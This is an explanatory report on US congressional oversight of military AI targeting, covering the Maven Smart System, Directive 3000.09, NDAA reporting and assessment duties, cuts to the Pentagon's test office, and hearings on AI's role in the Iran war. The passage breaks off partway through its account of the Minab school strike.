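# How Congress Oversees Military AI: Hearings, Funding Conditions and Accuracy Thresholds

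## AI in US targeting and the powers Congress has over it

The United States military uses artificial intelligence (AI) to help its people find and rank targets and choose weapons to strike them. The Defense Department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, buys much of this software from private companies and sets its own rules for testing and using it. Congress doesn't take part in those decisions, but it writes the laws that bind the department and controls its funding. Everything else Congress does about military AI depends on those two powers. Senators of both parties pressed for new limits in 2026, after the department fell out with the AI company Anthropic over restrictions on its model, Claude, and after a war with Iran in which AI helped pick targets and a US strike hit a girls' school in the town of Minab.

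### From a drone's camera to an approved strike

Officers call the steps from noticing something to attacking it the "kill chain". The explainer *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes in detail where AI enters those steps. It draws on Pentagon demonstrations and unpublished documents from the contractor Palantir.

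The chain starts with collection. Drones and satellites record images, while other sensors pick up radar returns and radio signals. AI helps some of the drones navigate, as Toh and Ayoub noted in *The Business of Military AI* (2026), a study for the Brennan Center for Justice. The sensors gather far more than people can review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite imagery company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images.

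The next step is detection, in which computer-vision models, which learn from example images to recognize kinds of object, scan live video and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a potential target. An analyst is supposed to confirm or reject each detection, and then has to find out what else is known about the object. The software also helps with this by combining data, which may matter as much as detection. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into its Maven platform in 2024, and the platform displays such sources on one map. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, has said that before such tools his people spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it.

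Only people used to interpret drone images. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, described how this has changed in Lee's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026), a report for ABC News. Around 2019, a model could detect 20 people in a drone image. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude, can also identify that none of the 20 were there yesterday, that they are standing next to a vehicle with a certain range, and that there are weapons near them. It can "almost write the first draft of the intelligence report", in Allen's words. An analyst reviewing that draft starts with its conclusions instead of the image, and a mistake in it may be harder to notice than a box that an image-recognition model has drawn around the wrong truck.

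Once someone has accepted the object as a target, the software proposes ways to hit it. A ranking algorithm compares the aircraft and other weapons within reach by factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a person then picks an option, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through the same sensors. By the time the person gives the order, software has found, described or matched nearly everything they are looking at.

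Maven speeds up targeting and reduces the staff it requires. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of an Iraq war cell with more than 2,000 staff. This comparison measures output per person, not how many of the targets were correct. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests Maven recognized tanks less often than human analysts did.

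### Support systems and autonomous weapons

Maven is a targeting support system, not a weapon. Such software finds, ranks or recommends targets for people who then decide whether to strike. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as a system that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, 2026). Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radars by itself as early as the 1990s, arguably fits this definition. The Pentagon also recognizes semi-autonomous weapons, which may attack only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

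Most of the US military's known uses of AI in targeting are similar to Maven. A shortage of analysts drove the effort, and software that analyzes images eases that shortage without anyone having to trust a machine to fire. Autonomous weapons remain uncommon by comparison. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says that lethal autonomous weapons are not yet in widespread development and that US policy does not prohibit them, contrary to a number of news reports. Just Security knew of no report that the United States had fielded an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but it also knew of no direct Pentagon statement ruling it out.

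The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less firm than the definitions suggest. Anduril, a defense company, makes a drone called the Altius that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final call on each attack. The drone counts as semi-autonomous because its maker and users have chosen to set it up that way. They could change the setup without designing a new weapon or needing a vote in Congress.

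A support system can also become more autonomous in practice if people approve whatever it proposes. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, instead distinguishes between AI that supports the chain and AI that controls it. Official statements make the same distinction. It is hard to enforce from outside because a log entry showing that somebody approved a strike looks the same whether that person studied the target for an hour or for ten seconds.

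### The Maven Smart System and its known uses

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to have AI sift drone footage. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main contractor. The project led to the Maven Smart System, a platform that NATO allies and commands across the US military now use. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS's figure of roughly 80,000 for a later date is a loose estimate, extrapolated from Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months.

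The Pentagon requested $2.3 billion in fiscal year 2027 for Maven and a companion platform, the Joint Fires Network. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a "program of record", meaning a formally approved program with its own place in the budget. He also gave the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office full oversight of the system. The office had previously split responsibility for Maven with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery and produced Maven's computer-vision models.

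Accounts of how the military has used Maven in combat come from both officials and journalists. The earliest case comes from Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, who wrote in a March 2026 book that the military used the system in the 2019 operation that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of ISIS. Toh and Ayoub add that tools from the project have identified targets for strikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen.

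The evidence linking Maven to Venezuela is weaker. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that the military had used Claude in the raid that captured President Nicolás Maduro, and CSIS says it did so through an unspecified Palantir system. That system may have been Maven, but the reporting does not establish that.

Officials have confirmed more about the use of AI in the Iran war, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video statement carried by Newswav that US forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Cooper did not name a product in the quoted remarks, but Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, named Maven in a sworn declaration in June 2026 for a lawsuit against the AI company xAI. Stanley stated that Maven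 workflows had enabled US forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against "2,000 distinct targets" in 96 hours, according to The Debrief, which quoted the document. Task & Purpose confirmed the declaration's authenticity.

The other widely cited figure, more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, is less well supported as a claim about AI. CSIS states as fact that Maven helped the United States strike that many targets, ten times what was possible before. Just Security attributes the figure to reports and writes that the military "selected" the targets, which is different from striking them. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* credits Claude, which it says "reportedly" helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks.

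None of this shows what the software contributed to any one strike. Stanley's sentence was part of a passage praising xAI's model, Grok, and it does not distinguish targets that AI found from targets that planners may have had on file and that AI only matched to an aircraft. Spread evenly, 2,000 targets in 96 hours is about one every three minutes, and 1,000 in a day is one every 86 seconds. These averages indicate the scale on which any human check had to operate, but not the time a reviewer had for each target, because many teams work at once and some of the checking may have happened before the war.

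### Directive 3000.09 and its overdue revision

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. The current public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on January 25, 2023. Its central rule is that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The people who authorize or operate a weapon must also follow the law of war, safety rules and the rules of engagement. According to the Department of Defense's summary, a weapon must show appropriate performance and reliability "under realistic conditions" before the military uses it. Some autonomous weapons also need a review by senior officials, and the 2023 version set up a working group to help with those reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment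 of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

The directive does not require a "human in the loop", a person who approves each attack, though official statements mislead on this point. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the directive requires a person to judge how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which can then operate on its own. The Research Service's reading must be correct, because the directive sets conditions for weapons that select and attack targets without further intervention, and it could hardly do that if it also required intervention every time.

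The directive also does not define "appropriate." US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment varies with the setting. The performance requirement is similarly vague, since the summary gives no figure for it. Outsiders cannot easily see how the Pentagon applies either standard. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual systems.

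The largest omission is Maven, because the directive governs weapons and Maven is software that draws up a target list for people to approve. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense policy bill would extend the directive to systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change" and compared the AI planning tools to a black box. Until a similar provision becomes law, the US military's best-known rule on autonomy does not cover the AI it has used most heavily in war, though the law of war and the ordinary rules of engagement still apply.

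Meanwhile, President Trump signed a memorandum on June 5, 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. Some Democrats feared that the update would weaken the human role. They had some reason to expect looser rules, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered in January that AI vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less worried because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress should put the human role into law. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December 2026. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the update without releasing it.

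### Who in Congress does what

Three pairs of House and Senate committees share oversight of military AI. The armed services committees write the annual defense authorization act (NDAA), which sets defense policy and authorizes programs. The appropriations committees, through their defense subcommittees, write the appropriations act, which supplies the money. The intelligence committees oversee the intelligence agencies, mostly in closed sessions, and write a separate authorization act for them. Maven has fallen under more than one pair of committees. An intelligence agency built its computer-vision models, which gave the intelligence committees a claim to oversee it. Feinberg's transfer of the platform probably gives the armed services committees more influence over it.

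An authorization lets a program exist on stated terms and says how much it should receive. An appropriation lets the department draw money from the Treasury, which the Constitution forbids without one. If the NDAA authorized the full $2.3 billion for Maven and its companion but the appropriations act provided half, the Pentagon would have half. If the appropriations act provides money that the NDAA left out, the department can generally spend it, although the rules of Congress discourage such appropriations. A policy in the NDAA can remain in force until Congress repeals it, while a restriction in an appropriations act normally expires with that year's money.

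Congress must authorize any new unified combatant command in law, including the Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth wants to run the military's drone efforts. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders planned to consult Congress by the end of December 2026. According to their memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if no legislation comes. Congress can therefore withhold the command's legal standing, but the department could still assemble a fair part of it using powers granted by earlier laws.

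Congress's powers over lawmaking and spending give it four tools. It can demand reports from the Pentagon or from its own audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In October 2026, the GAO found that Pentagon AI projects did not always closely follow the department's guidelines, as Eisner reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Congress can also hold hearings. At one on September 16, 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). It can set funding conditions, which withhold some or all of a program's money until the department does or proves something. Finally, it can ban a use outright or suspend a system until it performs to a stated standard. The Senate's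 draft of the 2027 NDAA, for instance, would forbid the military to let AI decide on the use of a nuclear weapon. Reports and hearings produce information but leave the Pentagon free to continue. A binding funding condition or a ban can stop a program, but it requires a majority in both chambers and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

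## Reports, notifications and audits that Congress can require

Much of what the US military does with AI is secret, and Congress relies mostly on the Pentagon to find out about it. Members may see classified information without a security clearance because of the office they hold, but their aides need one. Members read the information in secure rooms and cannot repeat it outside. Tighter rules apply to special access programs, the most restricted classified programs. The defense secretary must notify the defense committees 30 days before such a program starts and report on these programs every year, but can limit the details of some to the committees' chairs and senior minority members. Other members may vote on a program's funding without knowing it exists.

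A reporting law doesn't end this dependence, but it requires the department to report on a set date or when a specified event occurs, even if no committee knew enough to ask the right question.

A reporting requirement can also change what happens inside the department. To report which autonomous weapons it has approved, the department has to compile a list, and a senior person has to answer for it. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, call one such requirement a possible "forcing function". Pentagon offices compete for their leaders' attention, and a deadline set in law helps direct some of it to a subject. The commentary also describes how this can fail when busy leaders hand the work to subordinates, who write something that satisfies the statute and put off the hard decisions.

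### The duties now in force

Five duties from recent NDAAs matter most here. Each act is named for its fiscal year, so the "2026 act" became law in December 2025. In all five cases, the recipients are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers, known as the congressional defense committees, but not the intelligence committees.

| Duty | Trigger | What the committees get | What it omits |
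|---|---|---|---|
| Section 251, 2024 act | A change to Directive 3000.09 | A briefing on the change and the reasons for it, within 30 days | Any notice beforehand |
| Section 1066, 2025 act | December 31 of each year, 2025 to 2029 | Lists of lethal autonomous weapons approved, waived, under review or not approved | Test results and reasons |
| Section 1061, 2026 act | A waiver of Directive 3000.09 | Written notice within 30 days, with reasons | Later extensions of the waiver |
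| Section 1533, 2026 act | Completion of each of four steps toward assessing AI systems | A status briefing within 30 days | A required level of performance |
| Section 1535, 2026 act | January 31, 2027 | A report on planning for advanced AI | Any report on how the plans are carried out |

Congress enacted the oldest of these requirements, *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023), at the end of the year the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09. DefenseScoop (2023) reported at the time that the department had not confirmed whether any weapon had gone through the directive's senior review. The department doesn't have to brief the committees on a change to the directive until after making it, so they can't use the requirement to object to a draft. Officials may deliver the briefing orally.

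The revision that President Trump ordered in June 2026 would be the first to trigger Section 251's briefing requirement. If the Pentagon finished it on the president's deadline of September 3, it had to brief Congress by October 3. If the Pentagon is still working on the revision, it doesn't have to brief Congress yet, even if it has missed the president's deadline. Section 251 also names only Directive 3000.09, whereas the later laws cover any successor to it. The Pentagon might therefore be able to argue that no briefing is required if it reissued the policy under a new number.

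A year later, DefenseScoop (2024) described the Pentagon as still "tight-lipped" about which weapons it had reviewed. Congress responded with *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, which requires four lists every year. The Pentagon must give dates for approvals and waivers, but not for rejections. The first report, due on December 31, 2025, had to cover "all relevant time periods, as determined by the Secretary", so the secretary decided how far back it went. Although the section's title refers to deployment, the lists don't have to show where the military has deployed a weapon, how many it has or how well the weapon performed. The Pentagon must write the reports in unclassified form and may add a classified annex, but it doesn't have to publish them, which makes compliance hard for outsiders to judge.

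The 2026 act requires faster notice to Congress when the military waives senior review of an autonomous weapon. Three senior officials normally have to approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. Basumallik and colleagues write that any of these officials can ask the deputy defense secretary to waive the requirement in cases of "urgent military need". Under the 2025 act alone, Congress might not have heard of a waiver granted in January until the end of December. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* cuts the wait to 30 days and requires the notice to be unclassified, again with an optional classified annex. The notice must give the rationale, describe the weapon or technology and state how long the waiver should last. Congress placed this requirement in the permanent code of military law, with no end date.

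The Pentagon could still extend a waiver beyond the stated period without telling anyone, and Basumallik and colleagues suggest requiring an update when that happens. The Pentagon also wouldn't have to give notice when it decides that a weapon doesn't need senior review, because that decision is not a waiver.

Section 1061 also added legal reviews to the annual lists. This would let the committees learn that the Pentagon had waived a legal review, or that a weapon had failed one, but it doesn't entitle them to the lawyers' reasoning. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, interprets the change more broadly, as giving Congress visibility into the department's legal analysis.

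Directive 3000.09's largest gap is that it doesn't cover targeting support systems, and the three duties tied to it don't cover them either. If Maven recommended a hospital as a target and a commander approved the strike, none of the three duties would require a report. Arms Control Today reports that the Senate's draft of the 2027 act would add a repository of system failures and near misses.

### Section 1533 and the assessment of AI systems

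*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) is the provision most likely to apply to Maven. It orders the defense secretary to set up a team from across the department to write a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department uses. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, documentation and security requirements, compliance with ethical principles, and time periods for validating models. The team must also match the level of assessment to the risk of each use. Software that predicts when a truck needs new brakes would presumably get a lighter check than software that ranks people or buildings as targets, but the law doesn't define the risk levels.

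The secretary then has to assess every "major" AI system under this framework. The timetable is slow. The team was due by June 1, 2026, lead organizations for particular areas of use are due by January 1, 2027, and the framework is due by June 1, 2027. The assessments are due by January 1, 2028, seven months after the framework and about two years after the law took effect. By then the military will probably have replaced many of the models it used when the law passed. The president's June 2026 memorandum set a shorter deadline. Basumallik and colleagues note that it gave the Pentagon 120 days to update its procurement processes so that it could bring in the newest models quickly. That period ended in early October 2026, eight months before the framework is due.

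To count as major, a system must meet three conditions. At least 500 people in the department must use it in a year. It must be part of, or materially affect, an information system that is officially high-impact or whose compromise would do serious harm. It must also support military operations, training, planning or another department function, such as personnel management. Systems used only for research or testing don't count. Maven easily meets the first condition and very likely meets the other two.

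A targeting tool built for a special operations unit of 200 people would fall below the cutoff, no matter how lethal its use. Basumallik and colleagues similarly argue that some of the most powerful systems might be available to only a few users. The number of users helps in estimating how widely an error could spread, but it is a poor measure of how much harm one error could do. For targeting software, a test based on the system's purpose would serve Congress better.

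An assessment's usefulness also depends on what the Pentagon treats as one system. Maven combines several kinds of model, and an average score for the whole platform could hide a weak model.

Congress told the Pentagon to write standards for these systems but set no minimum level of performance, so a standard of 60 percent would satisfy the text as well as one of 99 percent. Basumallik and colleagues find this understandable up to a point, since a figure in a statute could soon be out of date and would be hard to change. That is a fair argument against a single number for all military AI, but a weaker explanation for why Section 1533 attaches no consequence to failure. The section does not stop the military from using a system that has failed its assessment or never had one.

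The department must brief the committees on "the status of the Secretary in carrying out this section" within 30 days after it completes each of the four steps. Because the deadline depends on completion, if the department falls behind, it does not have to give a briefing until it catches up. The section also does not entitle Congress to the results, so a committee that wanted to know how often Maven mistakes one object for another would have to ask separately.

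Another problem is that the law puts the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer in charge of the team writing the standards, so the office that oversees Maven also leads the work on the standards for judging it. The law does not name the test director, whose job is independent evaluation, as a member of the team, although the secretary may add others.

The department's priorities may also weaken the framework. Kraus points to the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026, which states that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy also creates a "Barrier Removal Board" to remove whatever slows AI down. A team working under those instructions could meet every deadline in the law and still produce a test that is easy to pass.

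*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) creates a committee of senior officials to plan for AI more advanced than any that exists, including ways for people to override it. The committee must meet at least every three months, and its report to Congress is due on January 31, 2027. The unclassified part of that report must be made public, unlike the reports on autonomous weapons. The committee ends on December 31, 2027, and Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own.

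The Pentagon was supposed to establish it by April 1, 2026. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by June 30 that it had done so, though the law doesn't require an announcement. In March, Senator Jim Banks had asked for a briefing on the plans. The law also doesn't require the Pentagon to tell the public whether it met the June 1 deadline for the assessment team, since any briefing on that goes to the committees.

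### What the auditors and testers can see

Three offices can check the Pentagon's reports to Congress. They differ in what information they can see and what they can force the department to do.

The GAO has a legal right to an agency's records, can sue an agency that withholds them, and can subpoena documents from contractors such as Palantir. But it cannot sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, and an AI targeting program can draw heavily on such material. It also cannot make an agency adopt its recommendations.

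The Pentagon's inspector general has broad access to the department's records and can subpoena outsiders. But the defense secretary can block an audit or investigation that involves sensitive operational plans or intelligence if the secretary judges that national security requires it. The inspector general must then tell Congress within 30 days. The inspector general also has limited protection from dismissal by the president. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed Robert Storch, who held the post, along with more than a dozen inspectors general at other agencies.

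The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, or test director, is the only one of the three whose main job is to find out whether weapons work. In operational testing, ordinary users try a system under realistic conditions. The director has access to the department's test data and must approve the test plan for a major program before operational testing begins. Before full-scale production, the director reports to Congress on whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The Pentagon can still buy the weapon if the report is unfavorable.

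GAO audits tend to examine whether officials followed a sound process. In October 2026, for example, the GAO found that AI projects didn't always follow the Pentagon's guidelines. This gives Congress a reason to doubt the department's assurances, but it doesn't show how often any system picks the wrong target. A December 2025 GAO audit, summarized in a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026), found that the Pentagon's general testing policies did not consistently reflect leading practices such as bringing in testers early. The gap was widest in the rules for the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending. Early involvement matters a good deal for AI, because testers who arrive late may find that nobody recorded the data they need.

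### The cuts to the test director's office

Congress created the test director's office in 1983, after a 91–5 Senate vote, because the military had fielded or nearly fielded weapons that did not work. In a memo on May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered immediate cuts to the office. Its authorized civilian positions fell from 126 (106 of them filled) to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth also ended its contractor support within seven days. In the memo, he estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year and described the lost functions as redundant or not required by law.

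The office has since regained some staff. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports 45 positions by September 2025, and the tables in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to the same total for January 2026. The group that assesses cyber defenses fell from 10 positions to 5 and then recovered to 9, while the land warfare group fell from 19 to 4 and recovered only to 5. The tables cover only 89 of the original 126 positions, perhaps because they leave out units that the reorganization abolished. One of those units handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, and seems to have been the part of the office closest to AI.

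The number of programs the office oversees also dropped, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. It had never fallen below 237 in the four years before that. Some programs left the list because their testing had ended or the Pentagon had canceled or merged them, and others because the office decided it no longer needed to oversee them. Even so, the number of programs per position rose from about 2.1 to 3.8. This is a rough measure, since the positions include administrative staff and exclude military personnel, but it fits what staff told the GAO, which is that they had taken on more programs, some in fields they didn't know. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped, and had fewer secure rooms for overseeing classified programs.

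New technology is especially likely to escape the office's oversight. The Pentagon's fast route for prototypes and quick fielding, the "middle tier of acquisition", is outside the office's formal mandate. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of these projects. By February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110, Military Times reports, and its staff feared the military services might use the route to avoid testing. The 2026 act also creates an alternative testing pathway for all new software programs, which Kraus lists among the act's measures to speed up adoption. The GAO's tables count programs without naming them, so they don't show whether the office is overseeing Maven.

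Hegseth has openly defended the wider trade-off, saying in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." His argument is that troops who wait years for a weapon are in danger too. The GAO agreed that the reorganization had streamlined some processes, and it identified no weapon that had reached troops with a defect the office would have caught before the cuts. But a smaller office is less likely to find such defects, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence that the cuts did no harm.

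Congress has tried to protect the office's funding, with little success so far. The 2026 act directed the defense secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job, according to Senator Warren's office. But the administration's next budget request would cut the funding by two-thirds, Arms Control Today reports.

By July 31, 2026, the office had also removed all of its unclassified annual reports from its website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded their return (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The law they cite requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version with no limits on distribution but, as they quote it, doesn't require the Pentagon to post that version online. If the office keeps sending such reports, the committees could publish them themselves.

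### Whether mandated reports change what the Pentagon does

There is little evidence, and most of it comes from the test director's office. In the explanatory statement for the 2026 appropriations act, lawmakers ordered a report within 60 days on how the cuts had affected testing. The office had not submitted it by May 2026, according to Military Times. An explanatory statement accompanies a law but is not part of its text. Agencies usually follow such directions because they want to stay on good terms with the committees that fund them, but there is no automatic consequence if they don't.

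The GAO's December 2025 audit of testing policies made 13 recommendations, and Senator Warren's office wrote on August 12, 2026 that the department had addressed none of them. Eight months is a short time to rewrite policies. By the GAO's count, agencies carry out most of its recommendations within four years, but those that take that long are of limited use for software that changes every few months.

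Congress did get the audit of the cuts that a Senate committee report had requested. The GAO started work in January 2026, briefed committee staff in May and published in June. The test director's office also began analyzing its own workload in response to questions from Congress. The audit can't be credited with the partial recovery in staff, because the office had reached 45 positions before the audit began.

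The three laws on Directive 3000.09 required the Pentagon to tell Congress first about changes to the policy, then about approvals, and then about individual waivers. Basumallik and colleagues see this as a prime example of lawmakers building on earlier requirements. Each law made it harder for the Pentagon to keep a decision to itself, but none is evidence that the Pentagon reviewed a weapon more carefully or rejected one because it would have to tell Congress. The annual lists must include weapons that failed review, so they could eventually provide a hint. Many approvals and no rejections over several years would suggest that the review stops very few weapons, unless weak proposals are dropped before they reach it.

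## Questioning officials in hearings and letters

In a hearing, members of Congress can ask about a strike that happened the week before and press an official whose answer falls short. Reports required by law cover questions set in advance, and Pentagon staff can take months to word the answers. Members can also send questions by letter, though they may wait a long time for a reply. They used hearings and letters a lot in 2026, often to ask what part AI had played in choosing targets in Iran. Officials gave many assurances in public but almost no figures.

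### How a hearing works

The committee's chair, who comes from the majority party, picks the subject and invites the witnesses. The minority can generally call some witnesses of its own, but it can't make a Pentagon official attend. Senior officials usually accept an invitation from the armed services committees, but the department has a say in whom it sends, which matters when the subject is technical. A defense secretary can state the policy on AI targeting, but an officer who runs a targeting cell is more likely to know how long reviewers spend on each target. Just Security's *U.S. Boat Strike Campaign*, a list of questions about US attacks on suspected drug boats, specifies that officials "with knowledge" should answer them.

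A committee can close a hearing when public testimony would reveal secrets. On April 30, 2026, senators questioned Defense Secretary Hegseth and General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in a secure room and then in public. The public part lasted just under three hours, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's official transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Budget Request* (2026).

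After the witnesses' opening statements, members take turns asking questions, usually for five minutes each, including the answers. In a House subcommittee hearing transcribed in Rev's *Military Innovation Hearing*, visiting members could also have five minutes, but only after every member of the subcommittee had finished. A witness who would rather not answer can use up the time with a long reply, and the next member often changes the subject.

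A witness can also take a question "for the record" by promising a written answer later. Members can send more written questions after a hearing, and after the April 30 hearing they had two business days to do so. Written questions suit requests for numbers because staff can look them up. But no general law sets a deadline for the answers, and far fewer people will read them than hear spoken ones.

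A committee that wants documents normally asks for them first. If the department refuses, the committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testify. The majority controls that power, so members of the minority mostly write letters. The Justice Department has maintained since 2017 that individual members have no authority to conduct oversight on their own, although agencies may choose to answer them. At the April hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren told Hegseth that he still hadn't answered a letter from her and other senators about his investments.

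If an official defies a subpoena, the full House or Senate can vote to hold the official in contempt, a crime that carries up to a year in prison. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it won't prosecute an official who withheld information because the president claimed executive privilege, the right to keep certain communications confidential. When the House held Attorney General Eric Holder in contempt in 2012, the department declined to bring charges. The House sued for the documents he had withheld, and the case lasted until 2019. A committee that needs to know how the military is using software this month can't wait for a court, and is more likely to get answers by holding up money or nominations that the Defense Department wants.

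Few refusals to answer come close to contempt of Congress. Officials more often say that a matter is classified, under investigation or hypothetical. Hegseth gave all three answers on April 30.

### The Anthropic dispute and the first questions about Iran

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and wanted to keep its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it wasn't trying to remove people from decisions to attack, but would not let a company set conditions on the military. In late February 2026, the Pentagon set itself a Friday deadline to decide whether to keep the contract.

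Three outside groups, the Alliance for Secure AI, Common Cause and Young Americans for Liberty, asked Congress to step in that week, according to Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash*. They were a more politically mixed group than usually signs such letters. They wanted the committees to summon Hegseth, obtain documents from the Pentagon and four AI companies, and require regular reports on AI in classified systems. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, said he was "deeply disturbed" and called for binding rules. A House Armed Services Committee staff member said only that the committee was tracking the dispute.

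Anthropic did not give in. Just before the war with Iran, Hegseth publicly labeled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that can shut a firm out of defense work, and the department made the label official in early March. Just Security reports that the department also signed a contract with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the military used Claude to help plan strikes on Iran after the ban.

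Hegseth did testify that spring, but at the annual budget hearings, where Anthropic was one of dozens of subjects. None of the five reporting requirements now in force includes the regular reports the groups had asked for.

At a hearing in early March, Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, asked Major General Steven Marks whether AI was helping with targeting decisions in the Iran operation. Marks replied that he couldn't go into depth in public about the LUCAS, an attack drone that Kelly had mentioned, and offered a classified briefing. The exchange appears in *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Presses on AI-Enabled Drone Strikes and Human Oversight*, a release from Kelly's office. Kelly's question was about the whole operation, and secrecy doesn't fully explain why he got no answer, because Admiral Cooper of Central Command confirmed in a public video during the same war that US forces were using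 AI tools.

Kelly then asked whether a person must make the final decision once a drone has identified a target. Marks said every weapon must comply with the law of armed conflict. That law requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but it does not explicitly require a person to approve each shot. Kelly pointed this out and told the chairman that Congress should write such a rule itself.

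The leaders of the House Armed Services Committee knew little more than the public did about how the military was using AI. According to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*, the committee's chairman, Mike Rogers, said that Congress couldn't see enough detail to know whether a person always approved strikes. "I'm not looking for detail like that", he added, because he already had too much to do. Adam Smith, the committee's top Democrat, wanted much more information and promised to push for classified briefings. Rob Wittman, another Republican on the committee, said that there was "never a situation" without a human in the loop. He may well have been right, but by Rogers's account Congress didn't have enough detail to confirm it.

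Rogers's remark suggests that secrecy was only part of the problem, since he could have asked for a briefing on Maven at any time during the war. The committee later proposed extending Directive 3000.09 to targeting software, which suggests that its members came to see a gap in the rules.

### The Minab school strike

On February 28, the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported at least 168 deaths, many of them schoolgirls. The National's *US Democrats demand answers to Iran primary school bombing* (2026) notes that the figure was unverified and that the school stood next to an Iranian military building. President Trump repeatedly said he had seen nothing to confirm US responsibility and suggested another country was to blame. Within days, US officials told Reuters that American forces had probably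 played a role, and by May, a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News described the strike as a US mistake.

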